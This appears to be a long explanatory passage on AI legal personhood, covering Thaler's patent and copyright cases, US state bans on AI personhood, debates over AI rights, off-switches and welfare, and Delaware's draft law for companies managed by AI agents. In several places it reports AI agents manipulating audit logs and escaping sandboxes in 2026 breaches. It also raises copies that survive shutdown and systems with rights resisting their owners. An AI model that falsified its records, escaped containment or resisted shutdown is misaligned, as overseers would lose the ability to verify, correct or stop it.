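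Thaler's four main cases took between three and seven years:

| Claim | Filed | Key word | Main ruling | End of the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK patents | October and November 2018 | "inventor" | UK Supreme Court, 20 December 2023 | Same ruling |
| US patents | July 2019 | "individual" | Federal Circuit, 5 August 2022 | US Supreme Court refused review, April 2023 |
| Australian patent | September 2019 | "inventor" | Federal Court (five judges), 13 April 2022 | High Court refused leave to appeal, 11 November 2022 |
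| US copyright | 2019 | "author" | D.C. Circuit, 18 March 2025 | US Supreme Court refused review, 2 March 2026 |

### Could a court still recognise an AI person?

The rulings suggest that judges would be reluctant to create AI persons. Appeal courts in three countries would not let Thaler name a machine on a form, a much smaller step than allowing it to own property or sue. They also left policy changes to legislatures. Some American state legislators fear that judges might create AI personhood on their own, but these cases give that fear little support.

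Nobody in Thaler's cases argued for AI personhood, so the courts did not reject that argument. The parties in Australia agreed that DABUS was not a legal person, and the UK Supreme Court noted that Thaler did not suggest otherwise. No judge heard evidence about whether DABUS was conscious or deserved rights.

Inventorship is also a separate question from personhood. Before *Thaler v. Vidal*, the Federal Circuit had held that companies and states cannot be inventors, although both are legal persons. An AI system with a company's legal status would therefore still not have qualified as an inventor, but it could have bought a patent from a human inventor, as companies do. Conversely, Beach's ruling would have made DABUS an inventor without making it a legal person.

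A future case might depend on the broader word "person". Many statutes give rights to a "person", which often includes companies, and a lawyer could argue that it should also include an AI system. That argument would be difficult to make in the United States, because the Dictionary Act's list of non-human persons consists of organisations such as companies and partnerships, and a judge would have to add software to Congress's list.

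A legislature could change the result in Thaler's cases by redefining "inventor" to include AI systems, but it would then have to decide who gets the patent. The Federal Court of Australia listed several candidates, including the owner of the computer, the developer of the software and whoever supplied the data. Thaler owned the computer and the copyright in the software, so his case did not show how hard that choice could be. If a drug company discovers a molecule by using one firm's AI model on another firm's computers, all three might claim the patent. The Australian judges also asked whether patents should become harder to get. An invention must not be obvious to an ordinary skilled worker in the field, and that may be too low a standard if the inventor is a machine.

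Legislatures can also deal with machine-made works without treating the machine as an author. Britain's 1988 copyright statute provided that if a computer generates a work with no human author, the person who made the necessary arrangements counts as its author. A legislature would need to give an AI system the capacity to own property only if it wanted the system itself to hold the patent or copyright.

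Congress may have less freedom than other legislatures. The US Constitution allows it to grant patents and copyrights to "Inventors" and "Authors", and the Copyright Office argued in Thaler's case that the Constitution itself requires an author to be human. The D.C. Circuit did not rule on that argument because it could decide the case under the Copyright Act alone. If the Copyright Office is right, Congress could not use its copyright power to protect works with no human author, even if it redefined "author" in a statute.

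## US state laws that bar AI from legal personhood

Four US states have passed laws that bar AI from legal personhood: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026. By September 2026 legislators had introduced such bills in 12 states, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). The laws have little immediate effect because AI systems already had no legal rights in these states. They mainly stop judges from recognising an AI as a legal person on their own initiative. Stephen Thaler's lawsuits, which sought to have an AI named as inventor or author, left that possibility open.

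### The four laws

Idaho's law began as a response to environmental campaigns. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) recounts that Tammy Nichols, a Republican state representative, introduced it in February 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT. She warned her colleagues that groups were using personhood to stop people from exploiting natural resources. Her first draft denied personhood to "animals", which include humans, and to "inanimate objects", which might have included companies. Within a week she replaced it with a version that specified nonhuman animals and did not affect existing companies. She conceded that nobody in Idaho was seeking personhood for such things, and called her bill "proactive". The House passed it 50 to 17 and the Senate 30 to 5 (Idaho Legislature, *House Bill 720*, 2022), and it took effect on 1 July 2022.

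The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* defines "person" as an individual, an organisation or a government body, and excludes AI. The definition took effect on 12 April 2023, according to the North Dakota Legislative Council's *2023 North Dakota Century Code Title Summaries* (2023). It replaced an earlier text that would have declared an individual's rights "superior and not equal" to AI systems, animals, corporations and government bodies, and barred all of these from personhood. Existing companies and municipalities would have kept their status under that text.

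AI Frontiers counts North Dakota's act as a ban on AI personhood. Liebman disagrees, because the act only governs how courts read the word "person" in state statutes, and his reading fits the text better. A North Dakota court cannot decide that a statute protecting every "person" also protects a chatbot, but the act does not prevent the state from expressly giving AI systems a particular right.

Utah's law bars any "governmental entity" from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI systems. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, a California Law Review article, notes that the law also excludes land, plants, weather and atmospheric gases. Walt Brooks, the sponsor, told a Senate committee that his bill "identifies 'personhood' as a human being, and that's it", although companies remain persons in Utah. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which brought the New York chimpanzee case, has challenged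 the law, arguing that it breaches the separation of powers between legislatures and courts. In 2026, *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, an essay in The Regulatory Review, described both the challenge and Tennessee's bill as pending, but by 1 September AI Frontiers counted the bill as law.

None of the other bills had become law by then. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but it died in the Senate on 14 May (BillTrack50, *HB3546*, 2026). Legislators in Ohio, Missouri, Wisconsin, Washington and South Carolina also introduced bills. In September, Adrielle Camuel, a Democratic representative in Kentucky, proposed one for 2027 to confirm that AI cannot be a person or shield anyone from criminal liability (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026). In November, *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) still gave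 the number of states with bans as "at least four".

### How the bills changed

The early texts mention AI only briefly. Washington's bill followed a local vote that gave the Snohomish River legal rights, and the bill's sponsor called it a response to "a radical, anti-development agenda". Its drafters copied a list of eleven categories from Utah's law, including AI, weather and astronomical objects. The drafters of bills in South Carolina and Missouri copied the same list.

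Starting in 2025, legislators in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin introduced longer bills that deal only with AI. The table compares Idaho's law (Idaho Code, *Personhood Status*, 2026) with Missouri's proposed AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act (Missouri House of Representatives, official summary of *HB 1746*).

| Subject | Idaho's law | Missouri's bill, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI, "environmental elements", nonhuman animals and inanimate objects | AI only |
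| Personhood | The state may not grant it | AI is not a "person" and can have no form of legal personhood |
| Consciousness | No clause | AI systems are "non-sentient entities" for all purposes under state law |
| Marriage | No clause | Any marriage or similar union with an AI system is void |
| Company office | No clause | Any appointment of an AI system as officer, director or manager is void |
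| Property | No clause | AI can own nothing; its assets count as those of a responsible human or organisation |
| Harm | No clause | The owner or user is responsible; the developer may be liable for defects |
| Companies | Existing kinds of company keep their status | Courts may make parent companies pay for significant harm in some cases |
| Expiry or review | No clause | No clause |

Some of Missouri's additions only spell out what a ban on personhood already implies, since something that is not a person cannot own a house. The clause on company office would change more, because, as AI Frontiers points out, the enacted laws do not address whether a non-person may run a company. Missouri's bill would forbid this, and would therefore conflict with any law like Delaware's draft for companies run by AI agents.

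### The sponsors' reasons

Many sponsors want to keep humans accountable. Oklahoma's, for example, wanted to prevent companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". An exclusion clause stops a firm from naming its software as the legal person at fault, but it does not identify who must pay instead. If a courier's delivery robot knocked down a cyclist in Idaho and nobody had been careless, the exclusion law would not help her.

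Missouri's bill might make the courier pay, because it holds the owner or user who employed an AI system responsible for any harm the system causes. This is not certain, because another clause treats poor supervision as possible negligence, which would hardly be necessary if owners always had to pay. If the courier had put its robots in a deliberately underfunded subsidiary, a court could also make the parent company pay for significant harm. Bryson and her co-authors had feared that firms would use electronic persons the way they might use such a subsidiary. These liability rules would work equally well without the bill's declaration that AI systems are non-sentient.

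Thaddeus Claggett, the sponsor of Ohio's bill, gave a religious reason for it, citing *imago Dei*, the doctrine that God made only human beings in his image. He told reporters that a donkey's ability to speak would not make it human. Ehrett (2026) develops a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, written for the Institute for Family Studies. He argues that the American tradition reserved rights such as free speech for humans because of beliefs about their created nature. He also expects lawyers to argue for AI personhood by analogy with existing law.

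The religious argument gives believers a reason to treat human rights as special, but it does not rule out juristic persons, which nobody thinks have souls. Hoel and Aguirre note that Pope Innocent IV traditionally gets credit for the *persona ficta*, or fictional person. In his 1250 commentary, he explained how a monastery could have certain rights but insisted that an institution without a soul could not have the same kind of rights as a human being.

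Other supporters worried about control over AI. Deseret News quoted Nichols as saying, "We don't want our children to be inferior to artificial intelligence." The Idaho Freedom Foundation, a conservative policy group, supported her bill, arguing that property rights include the right to own and control technology and that an AI system with its own rights could resist its owner.

Liebman thinks the sponsors of the Idaho and Utah laws created a moral panic. Nichols told her committee that an orangutan had kept its legal personhood when it moved to Florida, and that robots at a planned Texas brothel were about to get workers' rights. Liebman calls such examples "apocryphal". He also finds the laws incoherent, because they deny personhood to AI and animals for not being human but let companies, which are not human either, keep it. A legislator could answer that juristic personhood is a tool that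 a state may find useful for companies and harmful for machines. The newer bills also respond to a real demand. Brakel (2026), in *Should AIs be people too?*, reports that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, outlined the idea of "non-human corporations" in June 2026. Support for such laws has spread beyond the conservatives Liebman described, since Camuel and one of the Oklahoma bill's sponsors are Democrats.

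### The case in *The Rights Monster*

Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre, the president of the Future of Life Institute, make the fullest case against AI personhood. They discuss natural and juristic personhood separately.

Hoel and Aguirre argue that natural persons have rights because each is a single subject whose experiences continue over time and feel good or bad. An AI system would need that kind of consciousness to deserve the same status, they say. They do not rule out conscious machines, but they think the architecture of present neural networks makes consciousness unlikely. They add that even a conscious system would have the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood, and that this problem is worse for the most advanced systems because they are swarm-like.

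A user might start 1,000 copies of a model to work on one task and then close 999 of them. This would end 999 lives if each copy was a person, but perhaps harm nobody if the person was the model as a whole. The law has never needed a rule for counting such persons, because a human being has one body and one continuous life. This problem is a stronger argument against granting AI systems personhood than against protecting them, because a being with no lasting self might still feel pain for a moment.

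In *AIs are not people*, Belrose (2026), a former researcher on the inner workings of AI models, argues that software can never be conscious because people can copy it, reset it and run it again, whereas a living creature cannot go back to an earlier state. This does not seem to follow, because a person would still feel pain even if someone found a way to copy their brain.

Hoel and Aguirre's argument against juristic personhood applies whether or not AI systems are conscious. In *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* (2026), Hoel points out that companies have gained many rights over several centuries, including the right to spend money to influence American elections. He expects AI systems to gain rights more easily, because people readily see them as human and because they can argue for themselves. Some would use the rights they had to obtain more. A system that could own property,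 for example, could pay lawyers and lobbyists. Hoel also thinks that AI rights inherently reduce human control, because the purpose of rights is to provide freedom from control.

Some rights would be especially dangerous to give AI systems because the systems can be copied. If one company ran ten million copies of an AI system in a state with five million human voters, and every copy could vote, the copies would cast two-thirds of the votes. Limits on political donations would fail in the same way, because a million copies that could each give $1,000 could together give $1 billion. Copying does not multiply property, however. A system with $100 that makes nine copies of itself still has only $100 to divide among the ten.

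The danger therefore depends on which rights a state grants. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, argue that societies can grant the rights of personhood separately to solve particular problems, and AI Frontiers suggests banning AIs only from voting, or from access to bank accounts and the stock market. Hoel and Aguirre doubt that a state could stop at a limited set of rights. The history of companies supports their doubt only in part, because companies have acquired extensive rights but still cannot vote for Congress.

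Scholars also disagree about whether AI rights would help the firms that make AI. Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, compares AI rights to corporate rights, which in his view have weakened workers, consumers and voters. Su and Teo (2026), in *Can AI Agents have Rights?*, hope that rights for AI agents could instead counter corporate power over AI systems, and would not require sentience for them. The effect would depend largely on who exercised the rights, since a developer exercising them on its system's behalf would probably gain power.

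### Could the state switch off an AI person?

Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and several other prominent figures have warned that giving AI rights could make an off-switch illegal. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) reply that American law could allow an off-switch even for an AI system with the status of a natural person. Courts already weigh one person's rights against other people's safety, and the state can, for instance, quarantine someone with a dangerous infection if it follows a fair procedure.

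Alexander and Simon would let the authorities suspend a dangerous system while saving its current state and its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves. The suspension would be reviewed periodically or continually, and the system could resume if it proved safe. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify.

Their answer works best for one system in a known place. If a million copies each had a right to review, the courts could not keep up, and copies on foreign servers would be hard to find. Hoel and Aguirre prefer to keep every AI system under the control of natural persons from the start. They would also require AI systems to be registered and to make decisions that humans can read in court, so that nobody could use an AI system to avoid liability.

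### Bans with no date for review

The Regulatory Review's essay objects that the laws and bills include no process for reconsidering the ban. None has a sunset clause, which would end the ban on a set date unless the legislature renewed it. None requires a scientific review or distinguishes present AI systems from later ones. The essay suggests that Oklahoma could have limited its ban to ten years, or that a state could promise to reconsider if the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that the understanding of AI minds had materially changed.

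The essay exaggerates when it claims that each law closes the question permanently, since a later legislature can repeal a statute. But repeal would take a campaign, and AI personhood is not a popular cause. A sunset clause would force a new vote without one. The essay also warns that the laws could discourage research. In 1996 Congress forbade the federal disease-control agency to use its funds to promote gun control, and money for research on gun violence fell by 96%, although the rule did not ban such research. The comparison is loose, as the essay admits, because the AI bills do not restrict research funding.

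AI Frontiers warns that these laws could deprive courts of a useful way to deter AI agents. An agent with goals would need money and computing power to pursue them, so the threat of losing those resources could deter it even if it felt nothing. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AI property and contract rights, draws on similar reasoning. AI Frontiers concedes that nobody knows how well such incentives would work and that today's language models probably should not be legal persons.

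Supporters of the bans can reply that a mistaken ban is easier to correct than a mistaken grant of personhood. A legislature can lift a ban, but to revoke personhood it must take rights away from systems that may by then have money, lawyers and human sympathisers. This is a good reason to withhold broad rights for now, though a temporary ban would serve that purpose as well as an indefinite one.

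State bills that declare AI systems non-sentient go beyond what scientists have established. A legislature can decide how courts must treat a machine, but it cannot decide whether the machine has experiences. Statutes do define death and drunkenness, but those definitions rest on broad scientific agreement, which does not exist for AI sentience. According to The Regulatory Review, no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. It also cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30% that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within a decade. These are only opinions, and expertise in building AI is not expertise in consciousness, but the researchers were far less certain than the bills are.

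Better tests may not settle whether AI is sentient. In *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness*, Naaman and Pasquale (2026) argue that somebody must always interpret what a test has measured, so the result will remain open to dispute. They make this argument against claims that AI deserves protection, but it also undermines a statute that states as fact that AI is not sentient.

A sponsor could defend Missouri's declaration that AI is not sentient as a legal convention. Similarly, the US Supreme Court treated tomatoes as vegetables for customs purposes in 1893, although botanists class them as fruit. Missouri's phrase "for all purposes under State law" would allow that reading. But Idaho's legislature denied AI personhood without mentioning consciousness, so the convention adds little to a ban on personhood. It would matter mainly if someone later proposed a law to protect AI systems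 from suffering.

### Protecting AI for its own sake

Liebman cites the philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long for the claim that AI systems deserve moral consideration, even without proof of consciousness, if there is a non-negligible chance that they are conscious or soon will be. A demolition crew similarly searches a building that is almost certainly empty, in case someone is inside.

The possible harm grows with the number of copies. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that a certain kind of system can suffer, and a firm runs ten million copies of it in distressing conditions. Probably nobody is hurt, but if the system can suffer, the firm has ten million victims. Critics can object that the probability is a guess, and that multiplying tiny probabilities by huge numbers could justify almost any precaution. Sebo and Long's claim is easier to accept if "consideration" means taking easy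 precautions first, and more demanding ones only as the evidence grows.

Moral consideration does not require personhood. Idaho punishes cruelty to animals while denying them personhood, and a state could treat AI the same way. A law modelled on animal welfare statutes would put duties on developers and users without giving the machine rights. It would have to specify which systems it covered and what counted as mistreatment, and an inspector would need the power to enforce it.

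The Regulatory Review's essay recommends Britain's approach to animal sentience, in which a standing committee advises Parliament as the science develops. Britain's 2022 statute covers vertebrates, octopuses and their relatives, and crustaceans such as crabs and lobsters, although the essay suggests that Britain avoided legislating on which species qualify. Ministers can add other invertebrates by regulation. A legislature could similarly begin with a short or empty list of AI systems and let officials add to it.

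Defining mistreatment would be harder. A vet can recognise hunger or injury in a dog, but nobody knows whether deletion, retraining or a tedious task would harm an AI system. Its statements about itself are poor evidence, because its developer has trained it to talk in certain ways. In *The Moral Mandate for AI Non-consciousness*, Hoel objects that developers could manipulate a conscious system until it was happy with its situation, so neither its consent nor its welfare would mean much. He also thinks work on AI welfare is arguably already interfering with safety measures.

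Two proposals would avoid the problem by not creating conscious AI. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger wants a moratorium on research that could produce sentient AI. Hoel would design systems that are non-conscious according to leading theories of consciousness, an approach he calls "qualiaphobic". *Anima, Bicameral*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls the idea original but questions whether the plans would work. One plan is to remove the parts of a model that resemble structures linked to consciousness in humans. The post objects that the model might still be conscious, that it needs some of these parts for multi-step reasoning, and that models tend to rebuild what engineers remove.

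No jurisdiction is known to protect AI systems for their own sake. Liebman found that no court or government had recognised an AI system as a person, with one doubtful exception. In 2017 Saudi Arabia announced at a technology conference that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen, but never released a document confirming this. AI Frontiers mentions AI welfare laws only as something legislatures might pass in future.

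One AI developer's rules give its chatbot some protection. In October 2026 Anthropic announced a ban on users who were "abusive or cruel" to Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic wants us to be kind to our chatbots. This raises questions* (2026). Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told the newspaper that companies have good reason to discourage people from trying to trick their systems, because this could taint the training data, but he compared being cruel to a chatbot with being cruel to a toaster. The ban is a condition of using the product, so Anthropic can withdraw it, and nobody could enforce it in court on Claude's behalf.

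## Delaware's draft law for companies run by AI agents

A draft law in Delaware would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), a new kind of company managed by an AI agent. The company would be a legal person, but the agent would not. State officials want to test the idea for 30 months. Delaware matters more than its size suggests because nearly 2.3 million businesses, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, have their legal home there, according to Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026).

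### Companies without members

In 2014 Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, described a way to put software in charge of a company under existing law. His method uses a limited liability company (LLC), a flexible form of business whose owners, called members, set most of its rules in an operating agreement. The founder forms an LLC and writes into the agreement that the company will act according to a certain program's output. The founder then transfers the program and some money to the company and resigns, leaving it with no members. The company can still own property and make contracts, and the program controls what it does.

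Critics doubted that the statutes allow this. Many of the statutes give a company that loses its last member a limited time to find another before it must dissolve. Bayern thought the time limit was a default rule that the operating agreement could change. His critics thought legislators had never meant a company to continue indefinitely with nobody behind it. Bayern also suggested that two companies could own each other, so that each would have a member. No court is known to have ruled on either arrangement.

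Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, warned in 2018 that such "algorithmic entities" were possible and dangerous. He expected them to be especially successful at crime, because the police would have nobody to arrest. He also doubted that governments would stop them. States earn fees from the companies registered with them, so a state that banned algorithmic entities would lose business to one that allowed them.

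Gervais and Nay revived the idea in *Ensuring AI-run businesses follow the law* (2023), when language models had become good enough to draft contracts. They noted that several states do not require humans to oversee an LLC, and that an LLC can be left with no members if they all die. They wanted researchers to train AI systems to follow the law and to build other AI systems that check whether a business complies. John Nay founded Norm Ai, a firm that encodes law into AI systems, and became a leading promoter of Delaware's draft law.

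His partner in that project, Delaware's Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, was less sure what existing law allows. According to Government Technology, she thought an AI agent probably could not start an LLC in Delaware, because the state's rules contain too many "human touches".

### How Delaware's law could reach other states

Under the internal affairs doctrine, American courts apply the law of the state where a company is registered to decide who may manage it, what its managers owe its owners, and other questions about how it runs itself. If a Delaware AIC ordered goods from a supplier in Texas, a Texas court would ordinarily apply Delaware law to decide whether an AI agent could manage the company. Gervais and Nay concluded that AI-run LLCs could operate nationwide, and possibly worldwide, if even one state allowed them.

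The doctrine does not cover a company's dealings with outsiders. If the AIC's van hit a pedestrian in Texas, Texas law would normally determine whether the AIC was at fault. But Delaware law would normally determine whether the AIC's owner had to pay as well, which could matter more to the pedestrian if the AIC had little money. Texas could still require the AIC to hold a licence, and a court might refuse to apply a Delaware rule that violated the state's basic policies. Missouri's proposed ban on AI managers could lead to that kind of dispute.

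During the trial period, an AIC would have less reach than this. The draft gives participants limited access to the Delaware market and lets the state negotiate agreements with other regulators so that participants can operate elsewhere.

### The company, its member and its manager

The draft of 2 June 2026 is written as a bill of the Delaware General Assembly, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026). It would add two chapters to the state's laws. Chapter 80 would set up the trial as a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised test in which firms are exempt from some of the usual rules. Chapter 81 would create the AIC.

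An AIC could pursue any lawful purpose except banking, as long as it kept to a statement of purpose filed with the state. It could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. It would need exactly one member, which would supply the capital and receive the profits. An AIC that lost its member would dissolve, and one AIC could not be the member of another. These rules exclude Bayern's memberless company and the simplest version of his arrangement in which two companies own each other. They do not expressly stop an AIC from owning an ordinary LLC that then becomes the member of a second AIC, although officials could refuse to admit it.

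The manager must be an AI agent, which the draft defines as software that makes autonomous decisions and acts on predetermined goals "without routine human supervision or intervention". The member can retrain the agent and can dissolve the company at any time. If the company has no agent, the member must run it and appoint a new agent within 30 days.

Under the draft, the assets belong to the AIC, and only the member may sue in the AIC's name to enforce its rights. Press accounts have made the agent sound more independent. WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* reported that the agent could own assets and file lawsuits. One definition extends "person" to an AI agent, but only where the word refers to the manager, and it gives the agent no property or rights. A state law that only bars AI from personhood might therefore not affect AICs.

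Several reports also state that the member may be an individual, but this would not be possible during the trial. The reports appear to follow *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026), which announced the plan and described the member as "a person or an entity". Chapter 81 does define a member as an individual or a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or LLC. But it is subject to Chapter 80, which admits only entities organised under Delaware law, defines "entity" to exclude individuals, and requires the successful applicant to be the AIC's sole member. This is a small obstacle, because an individual can form a Delaware LLC and apply through it. Chapter 81's wider definition would matter more if the legislature later made that chapter permanent without the sandbox.

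The draft also covers legal claims that depend on a defendant's state of mind. To prove fraud, for example, a victim usually has to show that the defendant knew a statement was false. The draft would presume that an AIC knows any fact its agent stores or can derive from its training, and that the agent intends whatever an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. If an agent trained on chemistry textbooks sold a cleaning mixture that gave off poisonous gas, a court would start by assuming that the AIC knew of the danger. How much a large language model "can derive" from its training is an open question.

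### Capital and records

An AIC must be "adequately capitalized". It needs enough capital for its kind of business, and it must be able to pay its debts on time and continue operating. The Secretary of State would also set a minimum capital amount, which the draft doesn't specify. The AIC's cash and short-term securities must at least equal that minimum, and its total assets must exceed its liabilities plus the minimum.

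The member must put in enough money at the start and add more when the AIC no longer has enough. The AIC cannot pay money out to the member if that would leave it under-capitalised. The draft does not require liability insurance, which the European Parliament had wanted for robots.

The agent and the member must both document every action they take in a signed record. The member must keep the company's records for at least two years after the trial and let the state audit them. These records would be useful after an accident if they were accurate. In *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), the Canadian law firm Fasken cites recent reports of AI agents manipulating audit logs and asks how anyone could verify compliance if the agent can influence the evidence.

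Some descriptions of the plan include safeguards that are missing from the June draft. Fasken writes that the agent must check each action against limits encoded in its software. Krista Griffith, a state representative who worked on the plan, said an attorney would review the logs, according to Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Officials could add these requirements by rule or in a later draft.

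### Who gets in, and who can object

A committee with ten voting members would decide which applicants to admit. The Secretary of State, the Attorney General, the Chief Justice and the chair of the state's AI Commission would be members by virtue of their offices. The Governor would appoint two lawyers and two people with AI experience, and the Secretary of State would choose the last two members. Four legislators could attend but not vote. The committee would normally have 30 days to decide on an application, with one possible extension of up to 30 days.

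Applicants must describe the risks to the public and explain how they would test the business and wind it down. They must also swear that they have "the technical and operational ability to terminate" their AI agent. The committee must judge whether their plan for terminating it is sufficient, but the draft does not require applicants to show that the plan works. This is a weakness, given that agents got out of their test environments in the breaches of 2026. Switching off an agent on the member's own computers also may not stop a copy running elsewhere.

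Applicants can ask for exemptions from Delaware's statutes, regulations and licensing rules, but the agency responsible for a rule can veto an exemption from it. Criminal and consumer protection laws apply in full, and participants remain liable for civil damages. Nobody seems to know which exemptions firms would want. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee behind the draft, told Spotlight Delaware, a local news organisation, "We'll find out when people apply". When its reporter asked whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, the draft's main author, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, replied "fair enough" and said he did not think any company would do it.

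During the trial, AICs could trade only with other entities, not with ordinary consumers. They would have to tell each customer who the member is, when the trial ends and that Delaware does not endorse the business. These disclosures would not help a bystander injured by an AIC.

The draft leaves little room to challenge the committee in court. The committee's rules and decisions are exempt from judicial review under the state's Administrative Procedures Act, and nobody can appeal against its decision to admit or reject an applicant. The Secretary of State can suspend an AIC immediately, and the company can appeal only to the committee, which she chairs. These limits would help officials stop a dangerous agent quickly, but they would also prevent neighbours or competitors from appealing against the admission of a dangerous company. The Chief Justice's seat on the committee is also a problem,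 because appeals in disputes over an AIC's transactions go from the Court of Chancery to the Supreme Court, where the Chief Justice also sits.

The public would also see few of the documents. Quinn pointed to a clause that exempts records submitted to the regulators from Delaware's freedom of information law. The committee must, however, publish a final report, and it may publish interim results.

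That report could come too late to help legislators decide whether to extend the law. The trial would start within six months of enactment and last 30 months, and each company could test for up to 24 months. The law would expire 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extended it. The final report is due up to six months after the last test ends, so if that test ran to the end of the trial, the report might not arrive before the law expired.

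### A $5 million loss

A hypothetical Delaware LLC with $2 million of its own forms an AIC to arrange refrigerated transport for other businesses. The Secretary of State has set the minimum capital at $500,000, and the AIC holds $600,000 in cash and has no debts. These figures are invented because the draft sets none. The AI agent sends a shipment of vaccines to the wrong warehouse, where they spoil, and the wholesaler that owned them loses $5 million.

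The wholesaler has several routes to recovery.

| Whom it pursues | What it must show | Most it could collect |
|---|---|---|
| The AIC | The AIC broke its contract or is otherwise liable | $600,000 |
| The member, for the agent's acts | The AIC was under-capitalised at the time, and ordinary rules on agency or on piercing the corporate veil make the member liable | $2 million |
| The member, for misusing the AIC | The member used it for fraud or a wilful breach of law, or allowed business that it should have known was outside the stated purpose | $2 million |
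| The member, for its own carelessness | The member was negligent, for example in testing or supervising the agent | $2 million |
| The member, for missing capital | The member owed the AIC a further contribution | $2 million, if a court accepts the claim |
| The member, for money it took out | The payment left the AIC under-capitalised, and the member knew | The improper part of the payment |

The AIC passes the two numerical tests for capital because its $600,000 is more than the minimum and it had no debts before the accident. The wholesaler could still argue that $600,000 was not "sufficient" for a business that handled $5 million shipments. If a court agreed, the AIC would count as under-capitalised and the member would lose one of its defences. The wholesaler would then have to show that the member was liable under the ordinary rules.

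The wholesaler could also sue the member for negligence despite the liability shield, because the draft keeps members liable for their own conduct. It would have a good case if it could show from earlier records that the agent had confused the two warehouses before and nobody had corrected the problem. If the member had tested the agent properly and the mistake was unforeseeable, the claim would fail. That would leave the liability gap that worried the European Parliament for any damages the AIC itself could not pay.

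The duty to add capital might undo much of the liability shield. The member must contribute whatever the AIC needs to stay adequately capitalised, and creditors may enforce that duty. Once the AIC owes the wholesaler $5 million, it needs assets of more than $5.5 million to pass the test, but it has only $600,000. Read literally, the draft requires the member to put in another $4.9 million.

But another clause protects the member from liability for the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise" if the only ground is that it is the member. The member could argue that limited liability would mean nothing if the member had to cover every loss. The wholesaler would answer that the drafters expressly gave creditors this claim. A court would have to decide, so neither investors nor victims can be sure what the draft means. Jenkins (2026) mentions in *Alternative Entities*, a post on a blog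 for corporate lawyers, that the law professor Ann Lipton also questions whether an AIC would give owners the protection they expect.

The last route matters only if the member has taken money out. If the AIC had held $650,000 and paid the member $200,000 before the accident, it would have had $450,000 left. A member that knew the payment broke the rules would have to return about $50,000.

Even if the wholesaler wins against both companies, it can collect at most $2.6 million, because the people who own the member have limited liability too. It may collect less, since the AIC must usually reimburse the member's legal costs out of the same $600,000. The remaining $2.4 million is lost unless the wholesaler has its own insurance or a claim against someone else, such as the agent's developer.

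### A target for claims or a shield for owners

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that a legal form for AI agents would create a "defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". They think a ban would fail, and that if no American state offers autonomous businesses a legal home, the activity will move offshore, out of reach of any court. Callahan told Spotlight Delaware that agents are already making transactions and that nobody is clearly accountable when something goes wrong. As an example, he said Morgan Stanley was letting AI agents use its stock trading platforms.

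An AIC would be easy to sue because it would have a registration number, a named member, an office in Delaware and some cash. But existing companies such as Morgan Stanley are already easy to sue. Operators who run agents anonymously are hard to find, and they have no reason to apply to a committee that includes the Attorney General. The argument is stronger for honest firms that want to know in advance whether an AI manager's decisions are valid and who pays for its mistakes.

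WHYY reported that David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the plan "a solution in search of a problem". Existing law has not prevented an AI agent called Luna from managing a small shop in San Francisco since April 2026. Quinn writes that Luna sets prices and hires employees. Another law professor, Andrew Baker, predicted "an overly generous liability shield" without a developed policy reason for it, according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*. Jenkins asked why anyone would want to protect the owners of Skynet, the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films.

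The critics are right that the shield is a large part of the attraction. Zeberkiewicz himself described it as the incentive to take part. But the owners of an ordinary Delaware LLC already have limited liability, and the state does not require them to put in minimum capital or log every decision, so an AIC would be stricter in those respects. Its advantages would be the exemptions, certainty that an AI agent may manage it, and protection from some claims as long as it has adequate capital. A firm that wanted only to avoid paying victims might do better with an under-funded LLC.

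A more serious criticism is that an AI agent has none of the reasons a human manager has to be careful. Fasken notes that human managers fear losing their jobs and reputations or going to prison, and that they also have a conscience. The member still has its capital at risk, and its directors could face prosecution for their own crimes, but they may know little about what the agent does from day to day. Frank Burns, a Democratic state representative, thinks the liability protection would encourage people to use riskier models. Fasken raises the possibility of higher capital requirements for dangerous businesses, compulsory insurance or a guarantee from the parent company, any of which would reduce the wholesaler's uncovered loss.

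Supporters also argue that the trial is the safest way to learn. When people cited the breaches of 2026, Callahan replied that those agents had escaped from technical sandboxes, whereas Delaware's is a legal one. He compared the two to a firewall and a fire code, and said that nobody scraps the code when a fire gets through a wall. The comparison is partly fair, but a fire code requires walls that work, and an order to dissolve an AIC has little effect on an agent that its owner cannot stop.

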